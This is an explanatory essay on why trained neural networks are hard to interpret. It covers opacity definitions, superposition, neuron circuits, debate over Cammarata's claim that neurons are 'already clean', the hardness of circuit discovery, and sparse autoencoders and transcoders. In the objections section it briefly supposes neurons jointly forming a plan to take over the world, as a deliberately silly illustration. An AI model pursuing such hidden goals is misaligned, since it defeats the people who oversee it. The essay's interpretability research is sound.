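# The opacity of machine learning models, and what it costs to make models and their training interpretable

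## What it means to call a trained model opaque

A machine learning model is opaque when it works but people cannot explain it. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models and image classifiers, learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its developers may therefore be unable to say why it gave a certain answer or which training data led to it. Outsiders often know even less, because developers may keep the training data and methods secret. Machine learning now helps to score credit and diagnose breast cancer, and the people affected may well want a reason for the result.

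### From random numbers to a working model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It is made up of layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the activations still change with each input.

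A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Before training, the parameters hold random values and the predictions are worthless. The training program takes a small batch of text, lets the network predict each next token, and compares the predictions with the tokens that really follow. The comparison yields a loss, a single number that grows as the predictions get worse. For one token the usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct token: 0.69 if p was one half, 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. Calculus then shows, for each parameter w, which way a small change would lower the loss L, and the program makes that change:

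w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer chooses. The program then processes the next batch, starting from the parameters produced by the last one. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the same loop for image classifiers, with labelled pictures in place of text. At the end, the developers test the network on data that was not used in training, and either accept it or change the settings and train again.

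### Seeing every number

Hardly any of a trained model is hidden from its developer. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a network that learns to recognise objects can be written in under 100 lines of code, and students in a first course write much of such code. Anyone with the finished model can print every parameter, and every activation for any input. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) calls networks "fully transparent" in a plain mathematical sense, but adds that nobody can in general translate a trained network's formula into terms that describe the network's subject matter.

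Lillicrap and Kording argue that trained networks are hard to understand because they are hard to compress. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a short list for Go, despite a long tradition of instruction books. Recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of facts that follow from no rule. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them. A network that has learned thousands of such facts cannot be summarised on a page. As of 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not understand the compressed versions either. The argument assumes that understanding requires a compact description, and Lillicrap and Kording leave open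 that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks.

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that it is a mistake to call these systems black boxes, because people designed and built them and so know both their mechanism and their purpose. Designers do know the architecture and the training code, but this does not explain to a radiologist why the network flagged one scan and passed another, since the answer depends on parameter values that no designer chose.

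So far, using language models to read a trained model's parameters has not closed the gap between having the numbers and understanding them. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model given raw parameters could infer local statistics, such as the scale of the starting values and the number of training steps. To interpret what the parameters meant, it relied on prior knowledge of other models and datasets.

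### Secrecy, missing skills and scale

Calling a system opaque does not specify who cannot understand it, or why. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems that sort people and messages, such as spam filters, credit scoring and fraud detection. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code and would learn little if it were published. The third comes from the algorithms themselves and the scale at which they operate.

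The distinction matters in practice because the sources of opacity need different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy, and teaching (or hiring an expert) makes up for missing skills. Neither helps with the last source, which leaves even a trained engineer with access to every file unable to understand the model.

### Two definitions and a test

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, divides that remaining case in two. A network is inference-opaque when human experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output y for input x. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its training data produced its parameters. These definitions exclude Burrell's other sources of opacity because they assume experts who can inspect the model.

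A doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis with evidence from the patient's own case, such as a patch on the x-ray that looks like a tumour. She can also justify it from past experience, by saying that the symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer.

Søgaard then asks which properties of networks are enough to cause each kind of opacity. He starts with a model that everyone finds transparent, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing a property from an opaque network would be a poor test, because the network may stay opaque for other reasons even if that property is enough to cause opacity by itself.

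His starting models are a small decision tree and a small Naive Bayes classifier. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules, for instance one that labels red cylinders and blue boxes 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders 0. Naive Bayes estimates from the data how often each property occurs with each label, and combines these frequencies into a probability. A person can train and run small versions of both by hand. Søgaard's verdicts on the five properties are these:

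| Property added | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size (very many parameters) | Yes | No |
| Continuity (values on a continuous scale) | No | No |
| Nonlinearity (outputs not proportional to inputs) | No | No |
| Hidden neurons without a set meaning | No | No |
| Training in ordered batches | No | Yes, unless every order is sure to give the same result |

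Size makes a model opaque because human memory is limited. Suppose a Naive Bayes classifier calls a 50-word film review positive because it contains four positive words and two negative ones. That is an explanation, and it would still be one with eight positive words and four negative ones. But as the review grows, the list of deciding words becomes too long for anyone to hold in mind, even though Naive Bayes treats each word separately. A decision tree with a million nested conditions has the same problem. The origin of each number in a huge Naive Bayes model is still clear, because each parameter is a frequency in the data that anyone can count again.

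Continuity does not make a model opaque, because Naive Bayes uses probabilities and people follow it without trouble. Nonlinearity is a more widely defended explanation. The philosopher Zerilli holds that a linear model remains intelligible, piece by piece, even when it is too large to survey. Søgaard replies with a nonlinear rule that anybody understands, which outputs "confident" when a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. Short stacks of nonlinear steps are understandable too. Suppose one rule returns f = 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and f = x otherwise, and a second returns 4f + 3 if f is above 15 and x otherwise. A patient reader can work out that together they return x when x is at most 15, 4x + 3 when x is above 15 and at most 30, and 12x + 19 when x is above 30.

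The case of hidden neurons, those between input and output, is less settled. Søgaard compares them to compound quantities such as mass, which is volume times density, and argues that adding "mass" to a small decision tree does not make the tree obscure. But mass has a name and a use outside the tree, whereas neurons tend to respond to odd mixtures of properties, as *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) points out, and some weights may have no meaning at all. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks store more features than they have neurons. Søgaard's answer is that a mixture becomes hard to grasp only when it has many ingredients, so the difficulty again comes from size. He is surely right about mixtures of two or three inputs.

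He uses a thought experiment to show that batch training cannot cause inference-opacity. Random initialisation could, by extreme luck, produce exactly the parameters that another network reached through training. The two networks would be equally hard or easy to read, even though only one had been trained. Training-opacity, however, depends on the training history. The perceptron, a linear model with a single layer, can end up with different parameters when the same examples arrive in a different order. ID4 and ID5, which build decision trees example by example, have the same problem. A related method, ID5R, avoids it by guaranteeing the same tree for every order.

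### Do the properties act together?

One objection to testing properties one at a time is that a combination of them may make a network opaque even if no single property does. A network is large, continuous and nonlinear, and its hidden neurons have no set meaning. Søgaard replies that many networks lack at least one of these properties, since some omit nonlinear steps and others restrict their parameters to two values. Online random forests, which are collections of decision trees that grow as data arrive, have hidden variables and incremental training, yet small ones are easy to read. He also reports finding no example in the literature of a model that was both small and inference-opaque, and offers the "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none, without claiming a proof.

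The forests show that two of the properties together are harmless in a small model, but not that a large network is no harder to read than a large forest. Later work also casts some doubt on the hypothesis about small models. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, several of which read a short sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest. ARC's researchers fully understood a version with 10 parameters and more or less understood one with 32. Despite substantial effort, they failed to understand a version with 432 parameters, which gets 95.3% of sequences right. They worked out what five of its sixteen hidden neurons do (one keeps track of the largest number up to a moment earlier), but most of the other eleven are densely connected to one another.

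ARC's standard for explaining a model is more demanding than Søgaard's. ARC counts a model as explained when someone can deduce its accuracy from the parameters about as efficiently as by trying the model on random inputs. Søgaard could also deny that 432 is a small number of parameters, but 432 numbers fit on a page or two, and a person can follow a single path through a decision tree of that length. The interactions between parameters seem to matter a good deal, as well as the number of parameters, as the objection claimed. Søgaard concedes in a note that deeper networks involve more interactions. His result that size is enough for inference-opacity still holds, but the suggestion that nothing else is enough looks doubtful.

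### Two parameters with a lost history

Even a very small model can be training-opaque. Søgaard's example is a network with two parameters, trained on thousands or millions of examples in a random order that nobody recorded. To see the difficulty, suppose a model predicts w × x + b, with both parameters starting at 0. After each example, the training program calculates the error (prediction minus correct value), then subtracts 0.2 × error × x from w and 0.2 × error from b. There are two examples. In A, x is 1 and the correct value is 1; in B, x is 2 and the correct value is 0.

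If A comes first, both parameters move to 0.2, and B then shifts them to w = −0.04 and b = 0.08. If B comes first, the parameters don't change, because the untrained model already predicts 0, and A then moves both to 0.2. For x = 3, the first model predicts −0.04 and the second predicts 0.8. Both formulas are easy to read, but someone who receives only the pair 0.2 and 0.2 cannot tell whether B was in the training data, since A alone would have produced the same two numbers.

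After many passes over these two examples, both orders settle on w = −1 and b = 2. Søgaard allows for this exception, in which order stops mattering because training is guaranteed to reach a single answer. Training a large network has no such guarantee. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied thousands of networks and found that networks trained on the same task could perform equally well but differ greatly inside.

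Søgaard disagrees with Stein and Raidl about how far a full record of training would help. Søgaard holds that a network's history is inaccessible only while nobody has the record, and that in this respect networks compare well with human doctors, whose formative experiences cannot be recovered. Stein and Raidl doubt that access to the record is enough to make training understandable. Their wider notion of "learning opacity" covers any failure to understand how the weights move during training. They attribute it to sensitivity to the starting values, sensitivity to the training data, and feedback, since each update depends on the results of earlier ones. A network's developers can watch training happen and still be surprised by it. Replaying the record explains everything when a network has two parameters, but with billions the record would be too large to read, and someone would have to summarise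 it.

### Which methods answer which opacity

Researchers address inference-opacity by looking for a smaller description of what the trained model does. They split its activations into features, train simple probes to detect what a layer represents, or read the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Søgaard frames the general task as a trade-off, minimising the sum of the description's disagreement with the model and a penalty for the description's length. Shrinking the model is not enough, since a million-parameter network still has 50,000 parameters after 95% are removed. A related problem appears when a developer replaces one version of a model with the next. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this "update opacity" and classes it as a form of inference-opacity. The remedy in this case has to explain how the two versions differ.

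Training-opacity calls for other tools. Training data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to an output, and saved checkpoints and logs preserve training history that can't be recovered from the final parameters. A developer can also choose a training method whose result does not depend on the order of the training examples, if one exists for the task. People without access to the model or its records can't use any of these tools, so they must rely on the developer to disclose information or allow someone to inspect the model or its records.

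## Why the inside of a trained network is hard to read

The most direct way to read a trained network would be to study its neurons one at a time. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, collects those that activate a neuron most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. If every picture shows a dog's head, the neuron probably detects dogs' heads. After labelling enough neurons, the researcher could follow the weights from one layer to the next to see how the network combines a snout, ears and fur into "dog".

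In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues examined the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. They could interpret many of the neurons, but one responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one neuron that responds only to French and another that responds to six unrelated phrases.

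A polysemantic neuron responds to more than one thing, such as cats and cars, but passes only a single number to the next layer. A high number could mean either, and the next layer can distinguish them only by using other neurons. Researchers therefore have to study combinations of neurons as well as individual ones. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the original project. One response is to describe each of a neuron's meanings separately. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the texts that activate a neuron into groups and describes each group, but it does not explain why the groups share a neuron.

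### Fitting five features into two dimensions

A network with 1,000 neurons and one feature per neuron could represent at most 1,000 features, and the world contains far more. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and letting the features overlap. On this account, a polysemantic neuron is one that several features share.

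Superposition is only one explanation of polysemanticity. Suppose a network has to multiply two numbers, x and y. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, it might use some neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. A neuron that responds to x + y would be active whenever either number was large, so it might seem to represent two unrelated things. Superposition wouldn't explain this, because the network has only two quantities to represent and more than enough neurons to represent them separately.

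Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to draw. The input x is a list of numbers, one for the strength of each feature. The network squeezes this list into a shorter one by multiplying it by a matrix of weights W, and then tries to rebuild the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of adjustable numbers called biases. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the features the researchers marked as important.

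Each feature has its own column in W, which can be pictured as an arrow in the smaller space. Multiplying by W adds up the arrows of the active features, and multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far the sum points along each arrow. If the arrows have length 1 and only one feature is active, each feature's readout is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the active feature's arrow. Features with perpendicular arrows do not affect each other's readouts, because the cosine of 90° is zero, but a plane has only two perpendicular directions.

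Now put five features into that plane, as arrows spaced 72° apart, and give each feature a bias of −0.31:

| Feature | Direction | Readout when only 1 is active | After bias and ReLU | Readout when 1 and 3 are active | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
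| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, features 2 and 5 also get a false readout of 0.31. The bias cancels these false readouts and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only feature 1 is left. The bias also lowers the true readout to 0.69, but lengthening the arrows to about 1.2 and using a bias of −0.45 would bring it back to about 1.

The scheme fails when features 1 and 3 are active together. Their arrows add up to one that points at 72°, the direction of feature 2, so the network reports feature 2, which is absent, and misses both features that are present. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, in which "dog" and "heart" together are read as "apple". The network does read neighbouring features such as 1 and 2 correctly when both are active, so five of the ten possible pairs give the right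 result and the other five produce a false feature.

Superposition therefore works only when features are rarely active together. If each of the five features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.1% of inputs. A network that gave features 1 and 2 perpendicular directions and dropped the other three would miss an active feature on about 3% of inputs. If each feature is active half the time, two or more are active together on 81% of inputs.

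Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks behave this way. When every feature was active on every input, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and ignored the others. As features became rarer, it fitted four and then five into the same two dimensions, with the five arranged in the pentagon from the example. Larger spaces can fit many more features, because although a space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d.

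If each of the two dimensions were a neuron, the first would respond strongly to feature 1 and weakly to features 2 and 5, so it would look polysemantic. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* recounts the toy models' prediction that common and important features get their own neurons, while the many rarer ones overlap. In 2023 it was unclear how far this applied to full-scale language models.

If the hypothesis is right, a neuron is the wrong unit to study. The network could have packed its features in many almost equally good ways, so we learn very little from the mixture in any one neuron. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that try to recover the underlying features from the activations.

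### A few hundred neurons are sometimes enough

If every feature were spread across many neurons, isolating one behaviour with neurons alone should take a great many of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta. The main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". A circuit is a small part of the network that accounts for a behaviour, and the paper compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE latents.

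To test a circuit, they fixed everything outside it at its average activation and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb. They put this on a scale where 0 means the preference left when the whole network is fixed at its averages, and 1 means the preference of the intact model:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit alone − preference with everything fixed) / (preference of the intact model − preference with everything fixed)

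The researchers also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the rest of the network free. With a good circuit, the score is near 1 on the first test and near 0 on the second. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the circuit and 40 others to test it. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, so neurons did as well as SAE latents.

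Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because of where researchers looked. In a language model, each layer of neurons multiplies its activations by another matrix of weights before passing on the result, and this mixes the neurons together. Researchers had usually taken the mixed output as the thing to compare with SAE latents. Using the activations before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better way of estimating each neuron's influence, called RelP, which also needs only one backward pass through the network where the older method used ten. (A backward pass is the calculation that training uses to find out how each part of the network affects the result.)

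In a second experiment, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. The researchers found small sets of neurons that mapped the city to the state, and altering these neurons could change the model's answer. They also report supporting results on two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

Subject-verb agreement is a narrow behaviour, and the test sentences followed fixed templates, so other behaviours may need far more neurons. A small circuit can also be hard to interpret, since switching 200 neurons on and off doesn't reveal what each one represents. Still, the result removes one of the main reasons for rejecting neurons as a unit of study, at least for behaviours like this one.

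Some parts of a language model may still be in superposition. The layers of Llama 3.1 8B pass information through a shared list of 4,096 numbers at each token, and all 458,752 of its neurons add to that list. At most 4,096 directions in the list can be perpendicular to one another, so the neurons' contributions must overlap, even if each neuron has a clear meaning. Superposition could therefore describe the shared list well even if it describes the neurons poorly. That would also fit the much larger circuits that the researchers found after the mixing.

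### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

Arora and colleagues could count the neurons that matter without first showing that each has a single clear meaning. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that most of them do have one, though he calls the essay informal research and a working hypothesis. Cammarata helped write the 2020 paper on InceptionV1 and now works at Goodfire, an AI start-up.

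He began by returning to the cat-and-car neuron and asking what all its pictures might have in common. His answer was a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These further cases are important because an inventive observer can find a link between almost any two things, and a proposed link is more convincing if it also fits pictures that didn't suggest it. However, Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

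Cammarata also reinterprets the evidence that led researchers to the idea of superposition. The 2020 paper showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now writes that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

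He also thinks InceptionV1 was an unlucky choice of model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, which he attributes to flaws in the architecture that later designs corrected. When he retrained the network with those improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

Cammarata then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a network with fewer neurons should pack more unrelated things into each one. He reports that the smaller networks had coarser neurons instead. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger network has separate neurons for particular sorts of car. This is probably his strongest evidence, because the two explanations predict different results, but it comes from image classifiers, not language models.

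He proposes that most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things close to those it already detects, and then to things close to those. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well think it mixed unrelated things.

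Poor tools can also make a neuron seem to respond to unrelated things. *I Can See Everything*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to encoded web addresses. The Bengali text, once translated, and the decoded addresses also contained "pr" words. In another case, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool used only the text before each activation. The neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

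His preliminary figures for language models come from Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activation in this model can be positive or negative, and he counts each side, or "pole", separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

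These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one meaning. The Titanic neuron responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines, so someone who includes weak activations will count more meanings. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the score as precise. In the sets he has examined most closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he looked only at strong activations, but he notes that these samples were small.

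The 90% is not comparable with the 1.7% that Cammarata and others reported at OpenAI in 2023, as Mowshowitz's post points out. The models and the tests were different. In 2023 a neuron passed if a short description by GPT-4 could account for more than half of the variation in its activations. A closer comparison comes from Cammarata's return to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7%. Hindustan Times reports that, using modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so the definition of "one main meaning" is a much larger source of doubt.

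### Objections from other researchers

The essay drew excited reactions, and one OpenAI employee suggested it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Specialists were less enthusiastic. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says Chris Potts of Stanford University told the magazine that the post is little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

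Potts and Nanda have a good case on the language-model figures. People who propose a meaning for a neuron can easily be generous when they also decide whether it fits. A stricter test would give the description to someone else and ask them to predict the neuron's activations on new text, which is close to what the 2023 project did. For now, the 90% figure is a researcher's early estimate. Cammarata and his colleagues have promised a companion paper with technical results on modern language models, which others will need to check.

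Even if the figures were right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not explain how the neurons work together. Nanda gives a deliberately silly example in which a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks, when active together, form part of a plan to take over the world, which neither label would reveal. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, and says the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His colleagues worked out what some of the neurons in their 432-parameter network do, but still had not explained the network.

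Cammarata accepts that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter, but he is hopeful. He compares the task to a crossword, where each answer limits what the others can be. He argues that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that worry people. He also suggests, though he calls this highly speculative, that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what researchers need. The experiments so far mostly concern single neurons and small circuits, so they provide little evidence about whether he is right.

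### Searching for the neurons that matter

Even if every neuron in a model had a clear label, explaining a particular answer would still require finding the neurons responsible, and testing them one at a time can miss some. For example, if two neurons carry the same signal and the next layer uses whichever is larger, switching off either one changes nothing. Each neuron therefore looks irrelevant, even though switching off both destroys the behaviour.

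To catch such cases, a researcher has to test combinations of neurons. The Alignment Research Center's network with sixteen hidden neurons has 65,536 possible subsets, which a computer can try quickly. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, and the number of possible subsets of its neurons is about 138,000 digits long.

A search can be easy even when there are a huge number of candidates. A list of a hundred names has more possible orders than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet a computer sorts it almost instantly, because efficient sorting methods don't try every order. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a similarly efficient method exists for finding circuits. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks made of successive layers of neurons.

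They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given network contains a circuit of at most k neurons that produces, by itself, the same output as the whole network on a given input. A method that always answered this question quickly would also yield quick methods for many well-known problems in scheduling, routing and logic. Nobody has found such methods after decades of trying, and most computer scientists believe that none exist. Many of the questions they studied remain hard when some measure of the network or the circuit is kept small, and many also remain hard when an approximate answer is enough.

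Some more modest questions are easy to answer, however. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time, in any fixed order, until the output changes. The neurons that remained just before the change form a circuit that still gives the original output. Finding this circuit takes at most one test per neuron, but it may be much larger than necessary, because the researcher has shown only that one of its neurons is essential.

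These proofs concern the worst case. If NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as is commonly believed, no method can be both fast and correct for every network. But such proofs typically rely on networks built to encode a difficult puzzle, and a network trained on photographs or text may not resemble them. Training is also hard in the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that finding suitable weights is NP-complete even for a network with three neurons, yet companies routinely train networks with billions of parameters.

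Arora and colleagues had an encouraging result in Llama, where they found some 200 neurons that handled verb agreement almost perfectly. They scored each neuron's influence and took those with the highest scores, without searching through combinations of neurons. This method cannot guarantee that no smaller circuit exists, or that other neurons would not take over on sentences unlike those in the test. That may be acceptable for a working explanation of how the model picks a verb, but anyone hoping to prove that a model will never behave in a certain way would need the guarantee.

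## Splitting a model's activity into features and tracing how they combine

A feature that a network spreads over many neurons may still have its own direction in the activations, as each of the five features in the pentagon did. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such directions without a list of what they might represent. Researchers can then label the directions and use a related tool called a transcoder to trace how they influence one another as the model produces an answer.

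### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers first choose a place in the language model, such as the output of a middle layer. They run a large amount of text through the model and record its activations there, which gives one list of numbers, x, for each token. The language model's own parameters do not change.

The SAE is a separate and much simpler network. Its encoder converts x into a list of latent activations, f, and its decoder converts f back into an approximation of x:

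f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The matrices W and the biases b are the SAE's parameters, and σ is ReLU or a similar function. There are usually more latents than numbers in x. Each latent's direction is its column in W_dec. The decoder rebuilds x by multiplying each direction by the latent's activation, then adding the results and the constant b_dec.

Training looks for parameters that keep the following quantity low on average:

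‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second adds λ for each nonzero latent. Without this penalty, the SAE could copy x perfectly without finding any meaningful features. Given two latents for every number in x, it could store positive values in one and negative values in the other.

The pentagon shows how the penalty affects the choice of description. Suppose the activations x form an arrow of length 0.62 that points at 72°, the direction of feature 2. Feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 would produce this arrow, and so would features 1 and 3 together at full strength. Both descriptions rebuild x perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so training favours the first. That choice is probably correct if features rarely occur together, but it is wrong whenever features 1 and 3 were both active.

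The researchers choose λ, and an extra latent lowers the total only if it removes more than λ of squared error. For example, if a feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, leaving it out when its strength is a adds a² to the error. With λ at 0.25, the best SAE therefore ignores the feature whenever it is weaker than 0.5. Raising λ shortens the list of active latents, which makes it easier to read but leaves out more of what the model computed. If λ is too low, the copy is more accurate but has too many active latents to interpret.

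Training cannot minimise the number of active latents directly, because a small change in a latent's activation usually leaves that number the same and so doesn't show which way to adjust the parameters. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) takes a common approach: it states the goal in terms of the count but in practice penalises the sum of the latent activations. This penalty makes the SAE systematically understate features. For example, if a feature has strength 1 and the penalty's weight λ is 0.25, the total loss is lowest when the latent's activation is 0.875. Newer designs avoid this problem. JumpReLU sets a latent's activation to zero unless it exceeds that latent's threshold, while TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

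The number of latents an SAE keeps per input can determine whether it finds the right directions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment with artificial data built from 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 latents per input, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't check the setting this way.

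### Naming a latent and testing the name

A trained SAE provides directions without names. To name a latent, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for a common theme. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent that responds to "Byzantine art", "Eastern Roman Empire", and French and Spanish phrases for the same empire. "Byzantine Empire" is an obvious label for it. An SAE has too many latents for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels.

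A second step tests whether the label is accurate. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts a description of a latent from some examples, then predicts which new texts will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. Averaging these scores over all latents can make an SAE look more interpretable than it is because, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out, a hard-to-interpret latent that is active very often counts no more in the average than one that is hardly ever active.

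Labels can also be wrong in ways that researchers can't detect from ordinary text. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a language model adds two-digit numbers, a task small enough to test all 10,000 possible pairs. They found that one latent responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. From examples of text, it had seemed to represent sums ending in 5. The researchers made numerous mistakes of this kind, and they expect labels to be less reliable for latents with vaguer subjects, such as the many involved in refusing a request.

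Researchers can also test a label by changing the latent and watching what the model does. Anthropic found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and turning it up produced a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer. The cleanest way to make such a change is to add only the difference between the new and old latent activations:

x′ = x + W_dec(f′ − f)

Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that replacing x with the SAE's edited copy would also discard the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The experimenter then couldn't tell whether the edit or this loss had changed the output.

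### From copying activations to imitating layers

An SAE describes what the activations contain at one place in the model, but not how the next layer of neurons transforms them. A transcoder is trained to describe that transformation by predicting the layer's output from its input, again using only a few active latents at a time.

Ameisen and colleagues built what they call a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. If a(k) is the list of latent activations at layer k, the predicted output of layer ℓ is

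ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) a(1) + W(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where each W(k→ℓ) is a decoder from layer k to layer ℓ. This design makes explanations shorter, because language models often repeat or strengthen the same signal over several layers. When the researchers asked for the country that goes with Copenhagen as Croatia goes with Zagreb, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version reduced the whole chain to latents in the first layer.

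In the longer explanation, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The shorter explanation doesn't show this interaction, so it is misleading if the interaction also happens in the original model.

With a transcoder for every layer of neurons, the researchers could build a "replacement model" that uses latents in place of neurons. It keeps the original attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For a research model with 18 layers, the largest replacement had 10 million latents and picked the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test was fairly demanding because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original in half of these cases can't be trusted to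 explain a particular answer.

### Building an attribution graph

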